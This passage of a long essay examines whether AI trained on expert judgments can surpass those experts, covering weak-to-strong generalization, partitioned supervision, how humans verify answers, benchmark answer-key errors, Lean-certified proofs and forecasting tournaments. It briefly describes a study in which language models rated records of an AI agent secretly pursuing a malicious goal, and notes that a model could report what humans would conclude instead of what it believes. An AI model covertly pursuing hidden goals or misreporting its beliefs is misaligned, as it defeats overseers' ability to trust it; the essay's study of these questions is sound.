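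The model can also combine what different experts know, which Abreu and colleagues call *skill generalization*. For example, one expert may know who founded a company and another where that person was born, while neither can say where the company's founder was born. The team trained a billion-parameter language model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step questions that combined facts from different experts. It answered 34% correctly, against 20% for guessing based on which names occur together. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%, because the model then only has to recall two facts in turn, each known to some expert.

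Two-step answers of this kind fit the argument about verification well. No single expert had the answer, but the experts who know the two facts can each confirm their half, and they could have found the answer by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme doesn't cover discovering new skills. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

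### Experts who can only say no

Some questions cross so many fields that no specialist can answer them, but specialists can still rule out some answers. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's disease isn't cardiovascular without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use such judgments. Every question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The developer picks one specialist at random for each question and asks whether the answer lies in their field. A "yes" supplies the answer, and a "no" eliminates one option.

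The eliminated options are enough to estimate how accurate a model is. When the model is right, its answer is never the eliminated option. When it is wrong, its answer matches the eliminated option one time in K − 1. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoids the eliminated option, its accuracy A is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the eliminated one 90% of the time is right on about 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the questions. But an elimination carries less information than an answer, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many eliminations as answers for an equally precise estimate, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many with sixteen options and a model that is right 20% of the time. The team's test on Japanese financial reports, with sixteen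 industries to choose from, came close to the latter conditions, and the estimates from eliminations alone fluctuated widely.

Yin and colleagues also used the eliminations as a training signal, giving them as feedback to two programs that design AI agents automatically. The resulting agents outperformed manually designed ones on difficult science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. But the specialists were simulated. The team generated every "yes" and "no" from known answers, so the specialists never made a mistake about their own field. A real cardiologist who wrongly ruled out heart disease would mislead the training, and an error common to most cardiologists would do so repeatedly.

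A system trained this way may know more than any one specialist, because it learns from all of them, but it doesn't necessarily know more than the whole panel. If a developer asked all K specialists the question, exactly one would say "yes" and the panel would have its answer. The method saves a great deal of expert time when there are many fields, because developers don't have to ask every specialist every question.

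### A student with knowledge of its own

So far the model has used only what the experts collectively know. But a large language model is usually trained on a vast amount of text before it is trained on expert labels, and some of what it learns from that text may be more accurate than the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a model can outperform a less capable teacher. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the errors. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the stronger model is more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

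Burns and colleagues measure the effect against a third model, a copy of the student that they trained on correct answers:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about that much on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to make confident predictions. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, a task close to the judgments we would want from an expert panel.

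The usual explanation is that the labels only have to show the student model which parts of its existing knowledge to use, rather than teach it the task. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that scores 60%, learns from a teacher that scores 70% and ends up at 75%. This result is easier to explain if the two models have different knowledge, because the student can then gain the teacher's knowledge and keep some of its own.

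Recent theory explains when a student drops its teacher's errors and when it copies them. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze students that learn linearly, such as a simple output layer on top of a fixed network. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. It therefore beats the teacher if the error it filters out exceeds the error it would make even with perfect labels. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds the same split between inherited and filtered error in a related linear model, where the teacher's blind spots also limit how well the student can do.

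In this theory, the student's gain comes from failing to match its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes an earlier result showing that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the squared disagreement between them. A student that reproduces its teacher's labels exactly therefore has no guaranteed gain. This fits the inequality behind premise 1, and the theorem adds conditions under which departures from the target are improvements. Those conditions are demanding. In the linear case, for instance, the student must be able to represent the truth exactly.

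Training for longer can make a student worse. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, show that with plentiful data a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training, but further training can then degrade its performance. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, warn that too much optimization makes the student rely too heavily on the weak labels. In experiments on mathematics problems, *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) found that strong models overfit to their supervisors' wrong labels. Using a more capable student doesn't solve the problem, because it can also learn the errors more faithfully. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping and heavier regularization (penalizing complicated fits) among the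 usual explanations of why a student can outperform its teacher.

Human experts may be harder teachers for a model to surpass than small models are. Burns and colleagues point out that their strong models had probably never learned to represent the peculiar errors of a weak model. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will probably represent human behavior, including human mistakes, very well. Such a model could easily become a human simulator, reporting what a human would conclude rather than what it has grounds to believe. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that their strong models had already seen people do these tasks well, which made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A model would have no such examples for tasks that nobody has ever done well.

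Some methods try to keep the student from learning the teacher's bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate which labels to trust, because confident but wrong labels do the most damage when new questions differ from the training questions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) deals with teachers that have picked up a systematic bias, such as linking a disease to an unrelated demographic group. It proposes training the student a second time on the examples the student is most confident about, which should help if the student is less confident where it has absorbed the bias. But confidence isn't always a good guide, as the practitioners who judged A/B tests showed.

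Without an answer key, a developer may be unable to tell whether a student has improved on its teachers. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the questions, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. Training on the first teacher's labels reduces the error by 3 in one world and increases it by 1 in the other. Comparing the teachers doesn't help, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not the error they share. Li and Cai show that some correct labels can settle the question, and that the number needed depends on what remains unresolved about the teachers rather than on the size of the student.

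### Which ceiling each gain passes

Li and Cai also point out that a model can beat the best teacher without beating the teachers' combined answer, and vice versa. For a panel of experts, this distinction separates the gains as follows.

| Source of the gain | Passes the best single expert? | Passes the combined panel? | Owes anything to idealization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting away independent errors | Often | Not if the panel takes the same vote | No |
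| Modeling one judge | Passes that judge | Not shown | No |
| Copying whoever knows the subject | Yes, if specialists label mostly their own field | Can beat a majority vote, but not a panel that always defers to the right specialist | No |
| Combining facts from several experts | Yes | Yes, if the experts only vote | Not in training, though discussion could give the same answer |
| Ruling out answers field by field | Yes, if the specialists are reliable | Not if the developer asks every specialist | No |
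| Adding the student's own knowledge | Possible | Possible | No |

A model can surpass the best single expert even on questions that nobody could ever check. If nine independent experts are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. So in the claim that a model can surpass "the experts" only on verifiable questions, "the experts" must mean the whole panel, with its verdicts combined in the best available way.

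Even then, the claim holds only for gains that come from idealization. A student model that already answers some questions better than the panel may keep some of that ability through training, whether or not the panel could ever come to agree with its answers. But training rewards the model for losing this ability, and the developer needs at least some questions whose answers people can check to find out whether the model has kept it.

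## What it takes for humans to verify an answer eventually

People can find out that an answer is right in at least three ways. They can check it directly, by following the reasons once somebody lays them out. They can check it by its outcome, when a later event or an independent record shows whether it was right. Or they can trust its source, because the source has usually been right on similar questions that people have checked. A patient who hears that her wrist is broken might ask to see the crack on the X-ray, wait for what the surgeon finds, or trust the radiologist.

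Premise 2 requires that the experts can tell right answers from wrong ones, and under premise 3, humans could eventually verify any answer the experts can judge in this way. How much the argument proves depends on which of these ways of finding out counts as verifying.

If only direct checking counts, the conclusion is that no predictor could beat a panel on questions where people can't follow the reasons for the right answers. But premise 2 then becomes doubtful, because experts often learn what works before they learn why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. During that time, a panel that knew how patients had fared on aspirin would have given better advice than one that didn't, even though neither could have explained how the drug worked.

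If outcomes also count, premise 2 looks much more plausible. The conclusion still excludes questions that have neither reasons people can follow nor an outcome anyone will ever observe. The remaining exception is a panel that improves by deferring to a source it can't check, like the judge who adds up a long list by citing the predictor's own totals for each half.

If track records count as verification too, the argument excludes almost nothing. Whenever a panel would improve by some reliable method, people could eventually notice that the method is reliable and trust its answers. The argument still excludes some answers, because a track record has to come from questions that somebody checked another way, and those questions have to resemble the new ones. A forecaster's record on tomorrow's rain, for example, is a poor reason to trust their predictions about the climate in 2100.

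### Why checking can be easier than finding

In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is a product of smaller numbers, but his method didn't reveal which ones. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903, reportedly after three years of Sundays:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Finding the smaller factor by trying every prime number in turn would take more than ten million attempts. Checking Cole's answer takes one long multiplication, which a patient schoolchild could do on paper. The check is easy because the two factors are all the evidence anyone needs.

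People have also been able to verify some recent AI discoveries that they did not make themselves. For example, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved this by giving an infinite family of better arrangements. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

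Checking is not always this much easier. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route through twenty towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometers by adding up the distances. Confirming that no shorter route exists means ruling out all the others, and twenty towns allow about 60 million billion round trips. Some methods exclude many routes at once, but nobody knows a short check that always works.

People can also sometimes check a fuller answer but not a bare verdict. If a predictor is asked whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 has smaller factors and outputs only "yes", they have no factors to multiply. A predictor is meant to supply the panel's conclusion without the deliberation behind it, so direct checking requires somebody to supply the reasons too. Proposals such as debate between two AI systems try to provide them.

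Checking an answer can take a lot of work even when the reasons for it are written down. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes checking proofs in ordinary language as extremely labor-intensive. In First Proof, a test of AI models on unpublished research problems, two or three referees had to read the answers to each question. According to Harvard FAS, they graded the answers on a four-step scale from essentially flawless to rejected. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the top model scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026. A test with numerical answers would have needed no referees, but it would have shown less about the models' reasoning.

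*Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) distinguishes checks that take a small, bounded amount of effort from checks that need nearly as much competence as doing the work. A student who has never learned the correct form of a derivation will struggle to spot the faulty line in one, so checking a derivation takes them almost as much effort as finding one. Anyone who claims that humans could verify an answer therefore has to specify which humans, and how much they may learn first.

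People may also lack the materials to check an answer that they could check in principle. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with published code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### When the right answer wins the discussion

Before a panel can improve by discussion, a member who has the right answer must be able to convince the others. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986), two psychologists, called this property of a problem *demonstrability* in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*. They gave four conditions for it:

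1. The group agrees on a system of concepts in which to settle the question, such as arithmetic.
2. The group has enough information to reach the answer within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognize the right answer when somebody proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

The X-ray of the possibly enlarged heart meets all four conditions. Radiologists agree that the heart's width relative to the chest settles whether it is enlarged, the image contains both widths, all three readers understood the measurement, and one of them took the time to make it. Idealizing the experts can help with the second condition by giving them more information, with the third by training them, and with the fourth by giving them more time. None of these will necessarily help if the experts disagree about what would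 settle the question.

Demonstrability changes how a group's accuracy depends on its members' accuracy. Suppose each of n people independently has probability p of having the right answer, and one right member is always enough to convince the rest. Psychologists call this rule "truth wins". The group's chance of being right is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one right member is enough to convince the others ("truth wins"), a group of five people who are each right 30% of the time will reach the right answer 83% of the time. If the right member needs a supporter, the figure falls to 47%. A majority vote among the same five people on a yes-or-no question would be right only 16% of the time. In Laughlin's experiments, groups came close to "truth wins" on mathematical problems but typically needed a supporter on verbal analogies, where the right answer is harder to prove.

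In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil tested students on a well-known logic puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for instance, E, K, 4 and 7. Students must choose only the cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the E, often with the 4, but the right choice is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Of the 32 students who worked alone, 9% got it right, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

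If 9% of students can solve the puzzle, about 40% of such groups should contain somebody who can. The groups did much better than that, which suggests that some of them solved it together when no member could have solved it alone. The comparison is rough, because 9% of 32 students is only three people. But the result fits the puzzle, since a group can get to the answer once one student asks what a vowel behind the 7 would mean.

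*Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006) compared groups with their best possible member more directly. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in random order, and 760 students, working alone or in groups of two to five, had to discover the code. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, received its answer in letters, guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether the guess was right. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, while pairs only matched the better of two.

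These experiments support premise 2 under favorable conditions. When members can show one another what is right, discussion can lead a group to better answers than its majority vote, and sometimes better than its best member's. But the experimenters chose puzzles that meet all four conditions, and the participants were students rather than specialists. Without those conditions a group may never converge, but the experiments don't show that discussion is then useless. They also don't show that a group can improve only if someone demonstrates the answer, because a group can learn from outcomes too.

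### What the record shows and doctors cannot see

Photographs of the retina provide the clearest case of a model learning from outcomes with no reasoning to follow. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on images from 284,335 patients. The model learned to predict the patient's sex, among other things. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that the photographs contained this information.

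A panel of eye doctors with an extra week per photograph would presumably still have guessed, and so would a predictor of their idealized verdict. The Google model did better because its labels came from patients' records, so it could learn the difference even if no doctor could see it. Premise 1 still holds, since the model was predicting the recorded fact, not anyone's opinion. But direct checking is too narrow a standard for what humans can verify, because anyone can compare the model's output with the record.

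Korot and colleagues later tested whether the finding held in a different setting, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). They trained a model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It predicted sex correctly for 86.5% of held-out UK Biobank photographs but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital. A good record in one setting therefore gives only partial grounds for trust in another.

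Delavari and colleagues (2023) then helped doctors learn to do part of what the model could. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, they trained their own model and used pictures showing what influenced its predictions to develop 14 hypotheses about how men's and women's retinas differ. Nine of the differences appeared in a separate set of images, and five of those also appeared in another set. Men's eyes, for example, had longer blood vessels with more branches. The team taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had previously done no better than chance at telling men's retinas from women's and afterwards did significantly better.

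What humans can check directly can therefore expand. An outcome can show that a model has found something, and people can then study the model to learn what it found. An argument that counts only what today's experts could recognize would set the limit too low. But this route required recorded facts, which deliberation alone would hardly have provided.

Outcomes can also mislead if somebody measures them badly. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that synthesized dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had correctly identified what it made. Even with a physical outcome, somebody has to interpret the measurements, and experts can disagree about that too.

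### Forecasts, lost evidence and moral questions

People can verify a forecast by waiting. If experts disagree about whether a company will go bankrupt within five years, everyone can check in five years. The question counts as verifiable by outcome, but this helps the idealized panel only if c\* lets its members read newspapers from five years in the future. A predictor still wouldn't have those newspapers, so it would have to forecast the bankruptcy itself.

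A single forecast is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If an event given a 70% chance doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been sensible. Of 100 events with a true probability of 70%, about 70 will happen, give or take five. If the true probability is 60%, about 60 will happen, with a similar spread. So it takes roughly a hundred resolved forecasts to tell whether events given a 70% chance really have that chance or only a 60% one. Nobody will collect that many for events that happen once a decade.

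When the evidence about a past event no longer exists, people can neither check an answer directly nor wait for an outcome, so only a track record can give them grounds for trusting it. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022), by Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, shows how to build one. Their model, Ithaca, fills gaps in damaged Greek inscriptions. The team hid letters from inscriptions whose text is known and had historians and Ithaca restore them. Historians working alone restored 25% of the gaps correctly, Ithaca restored 62%, and historians who could consult Ithaca restored 72%.

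The same model can then suggest text for a missing part of the stone. Nobody will ever confirm that suggestion, yet it seems reasonable to prefer it to an unaided historian's guess. If that preference counts as verification, the missing text is verifiable, but "verifiable" then means little more than "worth believing". If it doesn't count, a model can probably beat experts on answers that nobody can verify. The percentages are also weaker evidence for preferring the model than they appear, because damage to real stones may not resemble the gaps that researchers make by hiding letters at random.

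Suppose experts disagree about a moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat octopus. If they agree that causing needless pain is wrong and disagree only about whether octopuses feel pain, biology can help. If they disagree about whether animal pain matters at all, they lack the shared system of concepts that Laughlin's first condition requires, and no later event would settle the disagreement. People could choose which source to trust by its track record on moral questions that now seem closed, such as whether it would have condemned slavery early, but they would grade that record by the moral views of their own time.

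Some philosophers hold that there is no moral fact beyond what people would conclude after ideal reflection. On that view, the idealized verdict is correct by definition, and a predictor could easily be more accurate than the panel's hurried answers. To check the predictor's answer, people would have to hold the deliberation, or as much of it as they could manage, and see what the panel concludes. The opposing view is that everyone could reflect perfectly and still be wrong. If so, humans may have no way to verify the answer.

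### Errors that mathematicians missed until something pointed at them

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check an answer, since mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote to test AI models. Other expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, but when Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. At the original release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty.

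Both estimates were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported the result on June 12.

| Part of FrontierMath | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
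| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical. The ranking of models changed little, but every score went up. The leading model at the time, Claude Fable 5, reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. One would expect higher scores if capable models had been giving right answers where the answer key was wrong.

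Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records earlier examples. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a faulty grading program had been rejecting correct solutions from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Another problem, one of the public samples, contained a mistake in its statement, and several models had correctly solved it as written rather than as its author intended.

The correction fits premise 2 well. Mathematicians had missed most of these errors in ordinary review, and Epoch AI's reviewers acted on them once an AI system showed them where to look. The errors were apparently demonstrable all along, but the first reviewers had no person or AI to demonstrate them. A model that predicted what such reviewers would conclude if pointed to the suspect line could therefore have been much more accurate than one trained on their actual approvals.

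This also shows why the ability to recognize an error is a poor guide to how many errors people will find. The first reviewers could apparently have found the right answers, yet 42% of the problems they passed contained errors. The corrected key may still contain errors that both the AI system and the human reviewers missed, particularly if they tend to overlook the same kind of mistake.

### Proofs that no person has followed

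A computer can completely check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, this guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the intended conjecture. The kernel doesn't detect a mistake in translating the conjecture into Lean, because the result may be a valid proof of a different statement.

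The translation is often far shorter than the proof, so checking it instead saves people a lot of work. This combines two of the ways to verify an answer, because people check the statement directly and trust the kernel to check the steps. They have good reason to trust the kernel because it is small enough to inspect and has a long record of use, though few of the mathematicians who rely on it have inspected it themselves.

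On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, but many others lack them. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalog of part of the collection, marks the families with a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the other results could have issues. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

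The warning proved justified within a day. Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research papers, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and some to correct the claimed results. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* credits researchers with identifying errors after the release. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but they came after only a day of checking, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to surface.

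When a manuscript has no Lean proof, mathematicians have to follow the argument themselves, and the writing makes this hard. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Experts may still manage to check these manuscripts eventually, but this will take time they have not yet put in, and nobody can know in advance which papers will pass.

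A Lean proof can make mathematicians confident in a result before they understand it. One of the results with Lean proofs is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians were "pretty sure" it was a proof, because of the Lean certificate, though almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked toward proving the conjecture for many years, found much of the text unclear. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied.

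Independent checkers have also found a mismatch between the formal and written versions of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the flaw is probably not fatal. OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the computer has confirmed a different proof from the one people read in the paper.

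At the end of October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of another famous problem, which is whether Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, is free of contradictions. The Lean version has about a million lines. Five physicists convened by OpenAI checked that it addresses the right problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page ordinary-language proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

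The five physicists have verified this result if reading the statement and trusting the kernel counts as verification. If verification requires following the whole argument, humans haven't done it yet and may need years. The argument's conclusion holds under either standard, provided that people could eventually get through the 1,147 pages.

The same proof is also evidence about what an idealized panel could have found for itself. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. If he is right, human experts with more colleagues and more time could have found the answer, and a perfect predictor of their verdict would have given it decades early. Witten thinks that the rest of the problem, which Balaban's work doesn't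 help with, is still far from a solution. A proof of that part might be just as easy for people to check, but Witten's remark is not evidence that a panel could have found it.

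## Cases where more time, information or discussion adds nothing

Ten mathematicians like Balaban might have finished the proof sooner, but many other panels would reach the same verdict with ten times the staff, and some would reach a worse one. In those cases, an AI that perfectly predicted the idealized verdict would gain nothing over the panel's actual verdict.

### Nothing left to learn

Discussion has little to add when a panel is already right. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small language models read 50 records of an AI agent at work. In 25 of them, the agent was secretly pursuing a malicious goal. The models rated how suspicious each record looked from 0 to 10, first alone and then as a group after discussion. On the harmless records, the highest average rating was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after it.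 There was almost nothing to correct, so the team based its analysis on the other 25.

A panel can also be wrong about something that no available evidence would settle. Suppose everything the experts could possibly find out leaves an event with probability p. Then the best accuracy anyone can expect on the question of whether it will happen is

max(p, 1 − p)

A panel that already answers "yes" to every event with a 60% chance is right 60% of the time, and further thought can't raise that figure.

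It is hard to know in advance how much a piece of information will help. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also asked their models to forecast 44 results of the 2026 soccer World Cup. The models had only the team names and their training data, which ended about a year or more before the tournament. The researchers compared the forecasts with those of Polymarket, where people bet real money and prices reflected the latest injuries and line-ups. The market was not measurably more accurate than the models' pooled forecast after discussion. Forty-four results are too few to rule out a modest advantage for the market, but a year of soccer news apparently made less difference than one would expect.

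Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, were also surprised to find that seemingly relevant facts did not make forecasts significantly more accurate. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 short summaries of facts that human forecasters had mentioned in comments on 202 questions about politics, economics, technology and science. The summaries may have left out something important, or the models may already have had most of the information.

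### More confidence from the same accuracy

Extra information can make experts more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, including eight clinical psychologists, a real patient's life story in four installments. After each installment they answered the same 25 questions about the patient's behavior and attitudes, each with five options, so guessing would get 20% right. After the first installment the judges were right on 26% of the questions and thought they were right on 33%. After the fourth they were right on 28% and thought they were right on 53%.

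In a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Paul Slovic reported the same pattern among eight expert horse-race handicappers. From a list of 88 facts about a horse's past performance, each handicapper chose the 5 he would most want to have, and then the best 10, 20 and 40. He then ranked the horses in past races using each amount of information. On average the handicappers were as accurate with 5 facts as with 40, but their confidence rose with every addition. Individually, three got worse with more information, two got better and three stayed about the same.

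With more facts, Slovic's handicappers also contradicted themselves more often when they judged the same race twice. More information can therefore make a verdict noisier. A model that predicted the handicappers' typical ranking could remove some of this noise, as Goldberg's formulas did for his clinicians, but part of what it removed would be noise that the extra facts had caused.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that people's confidence increased more than their accuracy as they received more information. They suggest that people don't allow for their limited ability to use the information. In one of the studies, college football experts predicted the outcomes of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011).

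More information can even make judgments worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov asked people to predict basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score. The half who also learned the teams' names were more confident but less accurate, presumably because what they remembered about famous teams distracted them from the score.

More information can still help experts. In *Role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who gathered more information before making an estimate tended to make better ones, at least where the information was predictive. The radiologist improved the verdict by adding a single number, the heart measurement, but a handicapper's fortieth fact probably repeats much of what the first five implied.

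Developers could be misled if they treat the experts' confidence as a sign of quality. A team might keep only the verdicts that experts feel sure about after deliberation. If Oskamp's judges were typical, a fuller briefing would lead more verdicts to pass this filter but would barely improve the experts' accuracy overall.

### Four months of argument about extinction

Discussion can also leave a disagreement unchanged. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, and the others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on questions that resolve within about two years. Astral Codex Ten's *The extinction tournament* describes the hope that combining the specialists' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good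 forecasts that both groups could accept.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that four months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters did not materially move either side. The median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups differed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

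The discussion may simply have been poor. In comments under the announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated topics and said he had wanted to set up calls. Another recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten most of his reasoning. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

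In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and one topic. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about the danger from AI and 11 skeptics worked together to find out why they disagreed so strongly. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

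A calculation shows why new evidence might do so little. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. Moving a skeptic from 0.12% to 20% would therefore take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208. If a worried participant who started at 20% interpreted that evidence the same way, their odds would rise to 52 to 1, or 98%. Even very strong evidence would therefore leave a large gap, unless the two sides also came to agree on how likely the catastrophe seemed before they saw any of it.

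*Agreeing to Disagree* (Robert Aumann, 1976) proves that ideal reasoners who start from the same prior probabilities cannot disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge among them. The tournament's participants must have failed to meet at least one of these conditions. Karger and colleagues suspect that many of them looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because nobody would discover for decades whether they were wrong. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

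The participants' forecasting records don't show whom to believe either. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they expected. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

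A model trained to predict what this panel would conclude after another four months would probably learn to repeat the panel's current median.

### Discussions that move people the wrong way

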